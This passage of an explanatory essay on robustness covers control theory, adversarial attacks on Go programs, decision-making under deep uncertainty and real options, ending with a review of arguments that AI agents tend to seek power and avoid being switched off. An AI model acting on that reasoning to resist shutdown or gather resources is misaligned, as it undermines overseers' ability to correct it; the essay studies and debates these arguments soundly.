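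Controllers for unstable systems with long delays can tolerate much less model error. The factor e^(pt) that Leong and Doyle derived for stick balancing is a lower limit on T. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a fixed linear controller can therefore tolerate model errors of at most 39% for the 1 m stick and 5% for the 10 cm stick.

### Doyle's counterexample

By the 1970s, the standard method for designing optimal controllers was linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. An LQG controller uses a filter to estimate the system's state from noisy measurements and chooses its action based on that estimate. If the model is exact, no other controller performs better on average by the designer's chosen measure. Engineers had also proved that controllers of this type have a generous safety margin if they can measure the whole state directly. In continuous time, they stay stable as long as the actuator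 has more than half its assumed strength.

*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no stability margin is guaranteed when the controller has to rely on the filter.

Doyle's proof is a single example with two linked variables, one measurement and one push. Left alone, the system is unstable, with a divergence rate of 1. The design depends on two numbers: q, the penalty on deviations relative to the penalty on pushing, and σ, the strength of the random disturbances relative to the measurement noise. The loop becomes unstable if the actuator's strength exceeds the assumed value by more than the fraction

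1 ÷ (d × f), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

If q and σ are both 60, d and f are both 10, so an actuator just over 1% too strong makes the loop unstable. If q and σ are both a million, an excess of one part in a million is enough. The filter estimates what it cannot measure using a model with the wrong actuator strength, and the controller reacts strongly to that estimate. Engineers had often raised q and σ as a makeshift way to make a loop less sensitive to errors, but in this example doing so leaves almost no margin.

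The result means that optimality alone guarantees no margin, not that every LQG controller is fragile, so designers have to check each one. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010), a design may work very well if the system responds exactly as the model predicts, yet be unstable if the response is 10% weaker or stronger. Doyle suggested designing the filter as if the system were subject to extra noise. That makes the estimates slightly worse when the model is right, so the designer again gives up some expected performance for robustness. Over the next decade, engineers developed H-infinity control, a set of methods that limit quantities such as T directly.

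### Controllers that learn as they go

A designer can let the controller adjust itself while it runs, rather than assume a set of possible systems. In the late 1970s, several groups proved that such adaptive controllers would be stable even if the system's parameters were unknown. But the proofs assumed that the designer knew the structure of the system's equations.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong. They simulated a system that a first-order equation describes well, except for a fast, heavily damped response that the equation leaves out. According to the equation, the loop is stable at any positive feedback gain, but the omitted response makes it unstable at gains above about 17. That limit seems safely distant, because the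 ideal gain is 1 and the controller started at 0.65.

They then set a constant target of 2 and added a regular disturbance with an amplitude of 0.5. The output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but the gain kept rising until the loop became unstable. The controller changes its gain at a rate proportional to the output error multiplied by the measured output. The disturbance appears in both, and a wave multiplied by itself is never negative, so the gain drifts in one direction for as long as the disturbance lasts.

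A constant disturbance had the same effect. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure, and halving the disturbance makes the failure take about four times as long. A fixed controller with a gain of 1 would have stayed stable, because disturbances cannot destabilise a fixed linear loop. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence.

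The journal version by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) appeared with an editor's note that the paper had "spurred much discussion" for years. Engineers later used the example as a benchmark, and a small unmanned aircraft with a newer type of adaptive controller passed a version of the test in flight. The counterexample is therefore an argument against letting a controller adapt without limits, not against adaptation in general.

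An adaptive controller had already played a part in a fatal accident. On 15 November 1967 an X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call it the first and only loss of crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014). The controller was meant to adjust its gain as air density changed.

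In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the trouble to the motor of an inadequately tested experiment, which caused electrical arcing a minute after launch. Ground controllers saw signs of malfunction but did not abort the flight. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin about three minutes after the arcing began. It came out of the spin after three turns, but seven seconds later the adaptive system began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, 26 degrees per second. The loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft.

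Engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching the system off when he took manual control, as the procedure required. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the circumstances in a detailed simulation and proposed an adaptive controller with a proof of correctness. The accident is ambiguous evidence against adaptive control. This was the aircraft's 65th flight and the fault lay partly with people and wiring, but the adaptive system did cause the aircraft to break up in a dive it might otherwise have survived.

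### Robust to the expected, fragile to the rest

Tuning a system for known disturbances can make it more vulnerable to others. For linear loops, this follows from Bode's integral. In the earlier example, the loop cut disturbances tenfold up to 1 radian per second and amplified them tenfold between 1 and 2. If its usual disturbances speed up from 0.9 to 1.5 radians per second, the errors grow a hundredfold, to ten times what they would be without control.

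Limited budgets can have a similar effect. Suppose a town has 100 units of protection to divide between river floods and sea floods, and a flood causes damage equal to 1,000 divided by the units assigned to its type. If 99% of floods come from the river, the best plan is to assign about 91 units to the river and 9 to the sea. Damage then averages 12 per flood, against 20 for an equal split. If conditions change and 99% of floods come from the sea, the average rises to 109 under the first plan but stays at 20 under the equal split.

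Leong and Doyle write that trade-offs between robustness and efficiency dominate the design and evolution of complex systems. They prove this only for cases like the stick. Outside linear control, such trade-offs are common but not universal, and better hardware or a larger budget can improve robustness and efficiency at once.

### Superhuman Go programs

A program's worst-case strength depends on the situation it handles worst, even if that situation is too rare to affect its average strength much. Suppose a program has a blind spot that comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000. Its average results hardly suffer, but an opponent who can bring about that situation in every game will nearly always win.

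Go is a good test of this difference, because the best programs are far stronger than people and there are only a few hundred legal moves at each turn. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues found a weakness in KataGo, the strongest open-source program, by training an adversary against a frozen copy of it. During training, the adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat it.

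The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save the ring from capture. The attack could still succeed when KataGo's search was increased to 10 million visits (search steps) per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was already in place: KataGo's developer had added positions with such rings to the program's training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of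 the board directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, 2023 network | Trick involving a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
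| Transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The adversary that used the elongated ring, for example, won only 4% of games when the defender made 4,096 visits per move. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computing power. But new attacks kept working, and training the elongated-ring adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. People find the differences between the rings subtle and can defend against all of them about equally easily. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the program's weakness comes from self-play, in which it trains only against an opponent that shares its blind spots.

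In Go, robustness need not reduce average strength, since a perfect player would be best by both measures. In other tasks, it may reduce average performance. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Training it against attacks lowered its ordinary accuracy from about 96% to 94.5%. The training also cut successful attacks on the network's main weak point by 96%, but a new attacker found another.

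Later network designs may be more robust. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers cut an adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. In August 2026 KataGo began using transformers to generate its training games, and its strongest rated network is now a transformer. The project's ratings come from games between KataGo's own networks, so they measure average strength. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested also lost to the ring attack, so switching to transformers does not by itself show that the blind spot is gone.

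Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, but unlike defeats of the kind described above, this one came from ordinary good play and a favourable start. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin had a two-stone handicap and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and protecting territory. The result therefore mainly concerns the gap in average strength, which was smaller than most observers had expected.

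The Go attacks show that a system can be far better than people on average and still lose to a simple strategy, but not that people could find one against a superhuman AI in the real world. The attackers in Go could practise against a fixed copy of the system for as long as their computing budget lasted, whereas people opposing an AI in the real world might get only a few attempts and face a system that changes after each one. An AI looking for weaknesses in human institutions might be in a better position, because many institutions publish their rules and change them slowly.

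## Choosing policies that hold up across many futures

Robust control needs a model and some limits on how wrong that model can be. People who plan flood defences or climate policy often have neither. They face deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. They can still look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of models or futures, even though it may not be the best plan for any of them.

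Suppose a town has to choose a water-supply plan without knowing whether the coming decades will be wet, average or dry. Plan A relies on the existing river, plan B adds a modest reservoir, and plan C builds a large desalination plant. The table shows each plan's value to the town in each future and, in brackets, its regret, which is how far that value falls short of the best plan's value in the same future.

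| Plan | Wet | Average | Dry | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (0) | 40 (25) | 0 (80) | 80 |
| B | 70 (30) | 65 (0) | 50 (30) | 30 |
| C | 20 (80) | 60 (5) | 80 (0) | 80 |

B has the smallest maximum regret, which the town can work out without any probabilities. Probabilities still affect which policy has the highest expected value. If p is the chance of a wet future, and average and dry futures are equally likely, the expected value of A is 20 + 80p and that of B is 57.5 + 12.5p. A beats B if p is above about 56%, and C beats B if p is below 20%. B is best between those two figures, so a councillor who puts the chance of a wet future at 25% and one who puts it at 50% can both vote for B.

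A forecast helps only if it can change the town's choice. Suppose the three futures are equally likely at first, and a forecaster predicts whether the future will be wet. If the forecaster is right 60% of the time, the chance of a wet future becomes 43% or 25%, depending on the forecast, and the town chooses B either way. If the forecaster is right 80% of the time, the chance becomes 67% or 11%. The town then chooses A or C, and its expected payoff rises from 61.7 to 68. With perfect foresight, it would be 81.7.

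Much of the benefit comes from having thought of B. If the town had only A and C to choose from, it would risk a regret of 80 either way. Greater intelligence could therefore improve strategy without improving forecasting, by producing better plans to choose from.

### Robust decision making

Real problems have far more than three futures. Robust decision making (RDM), a method for handling them, began at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's transition from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how imperfect computer models could help prepare for the next war instead of the last one. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), they asked which actions today would serve our long-term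 interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring.

Planners propose a policy, and a computer simulates it in thousands of futures that differ in everything the planners are unsure about. The computer then searches for the conditions in which the policy fails. Suppose plan B fails in 1,200 of 10,000 futures. The search might show that 1,000 of those failures are among the 1,300 futures in which the river loses more than a tenth of its flow and demand grows by more than a fifth. This combination covers 83% of the failures, and the plan fails in 77% of the futures that fit it. If the planners consider the combination plausible enough to worry about, they revise the plan, perhaps by adding a well field, and test it again.

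The revised policy often includes a rule for changing course. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the cost from getting too high.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared robust, optimal and precautionary strategies using a model of a village beside a clear lake. Development benefits the village but adds phosphorus to the lake. Above some unknown concentration, the lake suddenly turns cloudy, which costs far more than the development is worth. Next year's concentration x′ depends on this year's concentration x and on the village's pollution L:

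x′ = 0.2x + 0.1 + L, plus 0.25 if x is above the threshold

The 0.1 is the average natural inflow, and the 0.25 is phosphorus that a cloudy lake recycles.

The villagers believe the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.9, most likely about 0.8. If they trust that estimate completely, their optimal plan starts with L = 0.31, which raises the concentration from 0.125 to 0.435 in the first year. If the threshold is really 0.3, the lake turns cloudy at once. Even if the village then stops polluting altogether, the concentration settles at about 0.44, so the lake stays cloudy. Monitoring gives little protection because, in this model, the villagers can measure the threshold precisely only when the lake is already close to it.

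A university exercise, ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), reran a simplified version of the model. The table gives the average benefit to the village over a century, with later years discounted. The last row follows directly from the model's equations.

| Plan | Threshold is 0.9 | Threshold is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the best estimate | 15.2 | −310.8 |
| Cautious: start near zero, increase slowly | 7.3 | −17.4 |
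| No pollution at all | 0 | about 0 |

The figures here are only a guide to the pattern, because the exercise could not fully reproduce the original results and the cautious plan's settings were read from a graph. The cautious plan gives up 8 units if the lake is tough and saves 293 if it is fragile. If these were the only two possibilities, the "optimal" plan would be better only if the chance of a fragile lake were below 2.6%. The villagers' bell curve puts the chance that the first year's pollution crosses the threshold at about 0.5%, so the optimal plan looks safe to anyone who trusts the tail of that curve, but a villager who thinks there is even a one-in-thirty chance that the lake is fragile should prefer the cautious plan.

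Lempert and Collins tried three definitions of robustness: giving up some performance to be less sensitive to assumptions, doing acceptably well in many futures, and keeping options open. All three favoured similar strategies. They concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different policies to choose from. They also thought that robust methods capture the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its faults. One such fault is that a total ban on pollution prevents all development, even beside a lake that could easily absorb the pollution. But a village that compared only the largest regret for each policy in the table would still choose the ban, because its largest regret is 15, compared with 17 for the alternative.

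Other studies of the lake also favour robust strategies. *The Lake Problem*, a reading list on the model, includes a 2003 study in which people who maximised their expected benefit made the lake collapse repeatedly. Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, used a search algorithm to find strategies that balance several goals, such as clean water and income, and then tested them under different assumptions. The strategy with the highest expected benefit did much worse on every goal when the assumptions changed, while some of the others still did well. But all of these studies use a lake with a sudden threshold, where polluting too much is far worse than polluting too little, which favours caution. Robust plans would have less of an advantage in a problem where errors in both directions are about equally harmful.

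### The Thames Estuary

Planners of London's flood defences have had time to compare their assumptions with events. The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river, has protected the city from storm tides since 1982. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for the estuary based on adaptive pathways, which are alternative sequences of actions. Planners watch certain measurements, called signposts, and act or switch to another sequence when these reach set values, called triggers. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. The agency checks them every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten.

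The Thames Estuary 2100 plan fixes how high the walls must be at each stage but lets the dates change. If a wall must be higher once the sea has risen another 20 cm, the Environment Agency has 50 years to raise it if the sea rises 4 mm a year, and 25 years if it rises 8 mm a year. The design is the same either way, so the agency doesn't have to know the rate in advance. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes how the first full review changed the deadlines.

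| Step | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise walls upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

The review also kept more options open. The 2012 plan had favoured two options for the barrier, but their advantage over the others had since shrunk. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, seven options remain, and four of them have very similar balances of cost and benefit. Until it chooses one, the agency needs rights to land for all the remaining options.

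Adaptive plans still depend on forecasts, partly because signposts can be noisy. The agency wants to keep the barrier below an average of 50 closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. It closed the barrier 50 times in 2013–14 but five times or fewer in most years, and as of 2021 it had found no statistically significant increase. It therefore sets its deadlines from projections of sea level. It chose the highest of the UK's 2018 climate scenarios, which projects a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. By 2018 the sea at Southend had risen about 10 cm, at 3.6 mm a year. The agency noted that this rate was comparable to the scenario's, but the sea would have to rise by an average of 13 mm a year for the rest of the century to reach 1.15 metres.

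The plan also needs accurate short-range forecasts. The agency closes the barrier when it expects a tide to overtop the walls upstream, and uncertain forecasts lead to unnecessary closures. By 2040 the agency's forecasts must be within 20 cm for every high tide, or it may have to raise the walls earlier.

Replacing the Thames Barrier requires the longest forecast, because a new barrier takes decades to design and build. A trigger set at the point where the old barrier is failing would come far too late. In PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke points out that the first barrier came 31 years after the North Sea flood that prompted it, and argues for a decision before 2040.

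Cloke may be right. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that senior officials at the agency expected the barrier to need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Their reason, according to Greenwich Wire (2026), is that the gates are being used more often than the agency had anticipated. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that a replacement could cost at least £20 billion, more than double earlier public estimates, and take up to 30 years to build. If it does take 30 years, the decision must be made by some date between 2020 and 2030, which makes the plan's date of 2040 at least ten years too late.

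This is a press report of what officials told a newspaper, and the agency's published plan still gives 2070. The number of closures doesn't clearly support the officials' claim. The barrier was approaching its 200th closure in early 2021 and had passed 221 by the time Rosanes wrote, which is no faster than its average of about five a year since 1982. The same report includes a forecast of 50 closures a year by 2035, so most of the increase is still a projection. If the officials are right, the causes include wear on the structure as well as the sea. In 2021 the agency was monitoring the barrier's reliability and rated it high.

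### Do the scenarios contain a hidden forecast?

Critics object that planners bring forecasts back in when they choose which futures to test. Suppose the town adds a very wet future in which A is worth 120 and B and C are worth 20 each. The largest regret is then 80 for A and 100 for both B and C, so the town would choose A, even if the chance of such a future is one in a million. To leave this future out, the town has to judge it too unlikely to matter.

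The Thames planners had to make a similar judgement. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports a study that projected a sea-level rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100. The study also considered an ice-sheet collapse that could raise the sea by more than 15 metres by 2300. In the agency's scenario for 2100, the sea rises by well over 0.6 metres. The agency's planned steps end with a permanently closed barrage at some distant date, so for now it is not planning for a 15-metre rise.

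Defenders of RDM can reply that judging whether a future is plausible takes less knowledge than giving it a probability, and that planners can postpone even that judgment until they know which futures would change the decision. This does reduce what planners need to know, but the computer can only vary what is in the model. If a model of the Thames left out wear on the gates, no number of simulated futures would reveal that the gates might wear out early.

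Another weakness of regret is that it depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose the town adds a plan D that is worth nothing in a wet or average future but 150 in a dry one. B's largest regret rises to 100 while C's stays at 80, so a town minimizing its largest regret would switch from B to C, even though nobody wants D. Planners can avoid this by asking which plans are good enough. B is the only plan worth at least 50 in all three original futures, whether or not D is on the list.

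### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, developed by the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best guess and asks how wrong it can be before a plan fails:

robustness of a plan = the largest error α such that the plan is good enough for every value within α of the best guess

The planner chooses the plan with the greatest robustness and needs neither probabilities nor a limit on how large the error might be.

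The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap decision theory for years, including in a series of online reviews, *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). He argues that it evaluates plans only near the best guess, which may be far from the truth under deep uncertainty. Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100, and the best guess is 50. One plan works only from 40 to 60, so its robustness is 10. Another works everywhere except between 55 and 57, so its robustness is 5. Info-gap theory therefore ranks the first plan higher, even though it fails over 80% of the range and the second fails over only 2%. If the best guess were 30, the ranking would be reversed.

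Singh and colleagues likewise describe info-gap as a local sensitivity analysis around a small set of actions the user specifies. The criticism is sound when the guess is poor, though an analyst can repeat the calculation with several guesses. When errors are rarely larger than 10, the first plan is the safer one. The difference between the methods may also matter less in practice than in such examples. In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied both info-gap and RDM to greenhouse-gas emissions in a climate that might change abruptly, and the two methods led to similar, though not identical, recommendations.

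### Can planners avoid probabilities?

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities, object that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If the town chooses B and cares about average payoffs, it is acting as if the chance of a wet future were between 20% and 56%, so it might as well state that range and discuss whether it is reasonable. A Bayesian would also choose the cautious plan for the lake after allowing a 3% chance that the threshold is very low. On this view, the "optimal" plan failed because the villagers were too sure of their bell curve, and they should replace it with a better one.

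One reason to choose B is that a town or a government has no single set of beliefs. Its members can agree on B while disagreeing about the odds, and they would probably never agree on a full set of probabilities for thousands of futures. Probabilities based on past frequencies can also mislead when an opponent can bring about the rare case, as the attackers of the Go programs did. A weaker reason is that people dislike unknown probabilities. Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, contrary to expected utility theory, but this only describes how people choose, and they may be choosing badly.

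The two approaches work well together. A robust analysis can show which probability the decision depends on, such as 56% for the town or 2.6% for the lake, so people can concentrate on estimating that number. This is fairly easy for the town, since a rough idea of the climate may be enough to tell whether the chance is above or below a half. It is much harder for the lake, because the villagers would have to tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance of something that has never happened there.

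## The value of keeping options open

When people cannot estimate a crucial probability, they can sometimes postpone the decision until they know more. The right to act later, without the obligation, is called an option. Traders buy and sell options on shares. Economists use the term "real options" for similar rights over physical projects, such as a lease that lets its holder drill for oil at any time in the next five years.

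Business schools have traditionally taught that a firm should invest whenever the expected income from a project, discounted for interest, at least covers its cost. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argued that this rule is wrong for most large projects, because firms cannot undo them but can usually delay them. For example, a steel plant can only make steel, so if demand for steel falls, other steel companies will not want to buy the plant and its owner cannot get the money back.

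### A factory that can wait

Pindyck illustrated the point with an imaginary factory. The figures here come from his later textbook with Avinash Dixit, where the amounts are double the original ones. The factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one product a year forever, at no further cost. The product sells for 200 now. Next year the price will change to either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and then stay the same. The interest rate is 10%, so an income of 200 a year forever, starting next year, is worth 200 ÷ 0.1 = 2,000 today.

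The average future price is 200, so building now is worth

200 + 2,000 − 1,600 = 600

If the firm waits a year and the price rises to 300, the factory will then be worth 300 + 3,000 = 3,300, a profit of 1,700. If the price falls to 100, the factory will be worth only 1,100, and the firm won't build it. Waiting is therefore worth an even chance of 1,700, discounted by a year:

0.5 × 1,700 ÷ 1.1 = 773

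The gain from waiting comes from being able to decline to build. If the firm had to build next year whatever the price, waiting would be worth only 545, because the firm would lose a year's sales and save only a year's interest on the 1,600. The right to decline removes a 50% chance of losing 500, which is worth 227 today and raises the total to 773.

Waiting becomes more valuable as the future price becomes more uncertain.

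| Possible prices from next year | Build now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 200 for certain | 600 | 545 |
| 150 or 250 | 600 | 545 |
| 100 or 300 | 600 | 773 |
| 50 or 350 | 600 | 1,023 |
| 0 or 400 | 600 | 1,273 |

With prices of 150 or 250, the firm would build in either case, so waiting only costs it money. If the lower price is low enough that the firm wouldn't build, a wider spread between the two prices raises its profit in the good case and costs it nothing in the bad one (the payoff is convex). This holds even if the firm doesn't dislike risk. Pindyck shows that the firm should wait even if it can insure itself against the price change in a futures market.

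The firm also needs little foresight to choose correctly. If the higher price were 400 instead of 300, building now and waiting would each be worth 500 more, so the choice between them depends only on the bad case. With prices of 100 and 300, waiting is better whenever the chance of a fall is above 12%, so a firm that cannot tell whether that chance is 30% or 70% still knows it should wait.

### Irreversible choices

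Environmental economists had reached a similar result in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a piece of wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the two results are mathematically equivalent.

Suppose developing a valley now would bring a benefit of 10 this decade, and a developed valley will be worth 60 afterwards. A wild valley brings nothing this decade and will then be worth either 100 or 0, at even odds, depending on whether a rare plant that grows there turns out to have a medical use. A planner who works with averages compares 60 with 50 and develops now, for a total of 70. But if botanists will know whether the plant is useful by the end of the decade, a planner who waits can keep the valley wild if it is worth 100 and develop it and get 60 if it isn't, for an average of 80.

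In general, the planner who waits gets the average of the best choices, and the planner who decides in advance gets the best of the average choices:

quasi-option value = E[max(wild, developed)] − max(E[wild], E[developed])

Here E is the expected value. The difference is 80 − 60 = 20 for the valley, and it can never be negative. Economists who replace uncertain benefits with their averages therefore make irreversible development look better than it is. Fisher admits doing this too.

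The result does not always favor waiting. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis points out that both the cost of a policy and the damage it prevents can be irreversible. For example, a fishing fleet has few other uses. A government that delays a pollution limit keeps its money but may lose a lake, so it has to compare the irreversible losses on each side.

### When waiting pays

Waiting is valuable only if the decision is hard to reverse, delay is possible, and the delay brings useful information. In the factory example, the firm should build now if it could resell the factory next year for more than about 1,480 of the 1,600 it paid. If the firm had to decide next year from a market survey instead of the actual price, waiting would be better only if the survey were right at least 83% of the time.

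Some information comes only from acting. An oil company has to drill to find out how much oil a field holds, so it may learn more from a cheap test well than from years of waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher instead assumed the planner would learn about the future whether or not anyone developed the land.

Rivals reduce the value of waiting because they may take the opportunity first. Suppose the market has room for only one factory. If a rival will build during the year with probability c, waiting is worth 773 × (1 − c), which is less than 600 once c is above 22%. Two firms that each fear the other will build first may therefore both rush to build, although each would wait if it were alone. The firm that builds first then bears the risk that waiting would have avoided, an even chance of losing 400. A patent or lease that is about to expire creates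 similar pressure.

Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the theory predicts. Pindyck suggested irreversibility as one reason standard economic models had failed to explain investment well, but that is only indirect support. Ryan Kellogg's *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (2014) tested the theory directly with data on oil drilling in Texas. When markets expected oil prices to become more volatile, companies drilled fewer wells, and the size of the change was consistent with the theory. Drilling is a favourable case, since companies can easily postpone a well and read the expected volatility from market prices. Few firms seem to do the calculation explicitly. In a 2001 survey of 392 chief financial officers by John Graham and Campbell Harvey, only about a quarter said they always or almost always took real options into account. The others may get a similar result from a rule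 of thumb, such as rejecting any project that doesn't promise a very high return.

### Options as power

According to Pindyck, options to invest and grow account for a substantial part of most firms' market value. Firms get these options from patents, land, technical knowledge and reputation, often long before they know how they will use them. An agent with almost any goal could also acquire resources before knowing how it will use them, because money, energy and computing power are useful for many purposes. It would also have to continue existing to pursue any of those purposes.

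In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have reasons to acquire resources and protect themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few intermediate goals help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed these goals as survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares later formalized the argument with a model in which an agent divides its resources among separate regions.

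*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general theorem. The paper describes an agent's goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to every state the agent can be in. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose an AI system can let its operators switch it off, which leads to outcome S, or stay on and then choose between outcomes A, B and C. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these outcomes. The optimal policy is to accept being switched off in the six cases where S has the highest reward, and to stay on in the other 18.

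The proof pairs assignments, so it does not require counting every case. Swapping the rewards of S and A turns any assignment that favours S into one that favours staying on, and no two assignments turn into the same one. So at least as many assignments favour staying on as favour switching off. The same argument works whenever the possibilities on one branch include a relabelled copy of those on the other. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

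They define an agent's power in a state as the average reward it could achieve from there, taken over many reward functions. If the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose among n lasting outcomes has a power of n ÷ (n + 1). In the example, power is 0.5 after the system has been switched off and 0.75 if it stays on. With a thousand outcomes, it is 0.999.

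This is related to Arrow and Fisher's result. In both cases, the best choice from a larger set is at least as good as the best from a smaller one, and someone who does not yet know what will be valuable gains from having the larger set. The unknown is the valley's future worth in Arrow and Fisher's case and the AI's goals in this one.

### How much the theorem shows

Turner and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the theorem. It covers optimal policies, and real systems are rarely optimal. It also does not show when an agent that gains power takes it from others, though they conjecture that this often happens. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli partly addressed the first limit in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) by extending the result to many non-optimal decision procedures, provided that changing a procedure's settings can redirect it from one outcome to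 another.

A more serious objection is that nobody picks an AI's goals by shuffling rewards. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour a crime. That doesn't make the person lucky to be decent, because people don't get their values by shuffling. Thorstad thinks a capable AI with reasonable training data would likewise learn that disempowering humanity is worse than being switched off.

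Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, but note that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad answers that language models already understand such things. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up its research. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer about an imaginary case may not match how it acts.

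Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one describes the outcomes. Suppose that instead of switching the system off, the operators offer it a permanent retreat where it can do nothing but count sheep in any of ten different ways. There are now ten outcomes in the retreat and three outside it, so 77% of the assignments (10/13) favour the retreat. This may seem absurd, because a sensible agent would regard the ten ways of counting sheep as nearly the same. But that objection assumes something about the agent's goals, and the theorem was meant to hold without such assumptions.

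Finally, Thorstad argues that valuing options doesn't mean seizing them whatever the consequences. Most people would find more money useful, but they don't rob banks. If resisting the operators in the decision tree reduces the agent's reward by 0.5, where rewards range from 0 to 1, the share of reward functions that favour staying on falls from 75% to 27%. With that penalty, the share never exceeds half, however many outcomes the agent can choose from. But if a capable agent could resist with little loss of reward, most of the original tendency to stay on would return.

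### Does survival keep more options open?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, agrees to suppose that an AI's desires are random and asks what would follow. In a single choice between two actions, each is equally likely to be the better one. In a series of choices, the agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve its present desires, and actions that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no similar tendency towards survival or resources. (Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even the tendency to preserve desires.)

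In Russian roulette, keeping more options open can conflict with staying alive. Suppose an agent can either stop playing for good or fire again, up to nine times in total. It has ten possible plans, one for each number of shots from zero to nine, and nine of them begin with firing the gun. An agent that is equally likely to adopt any of these plans will probably risk its life.

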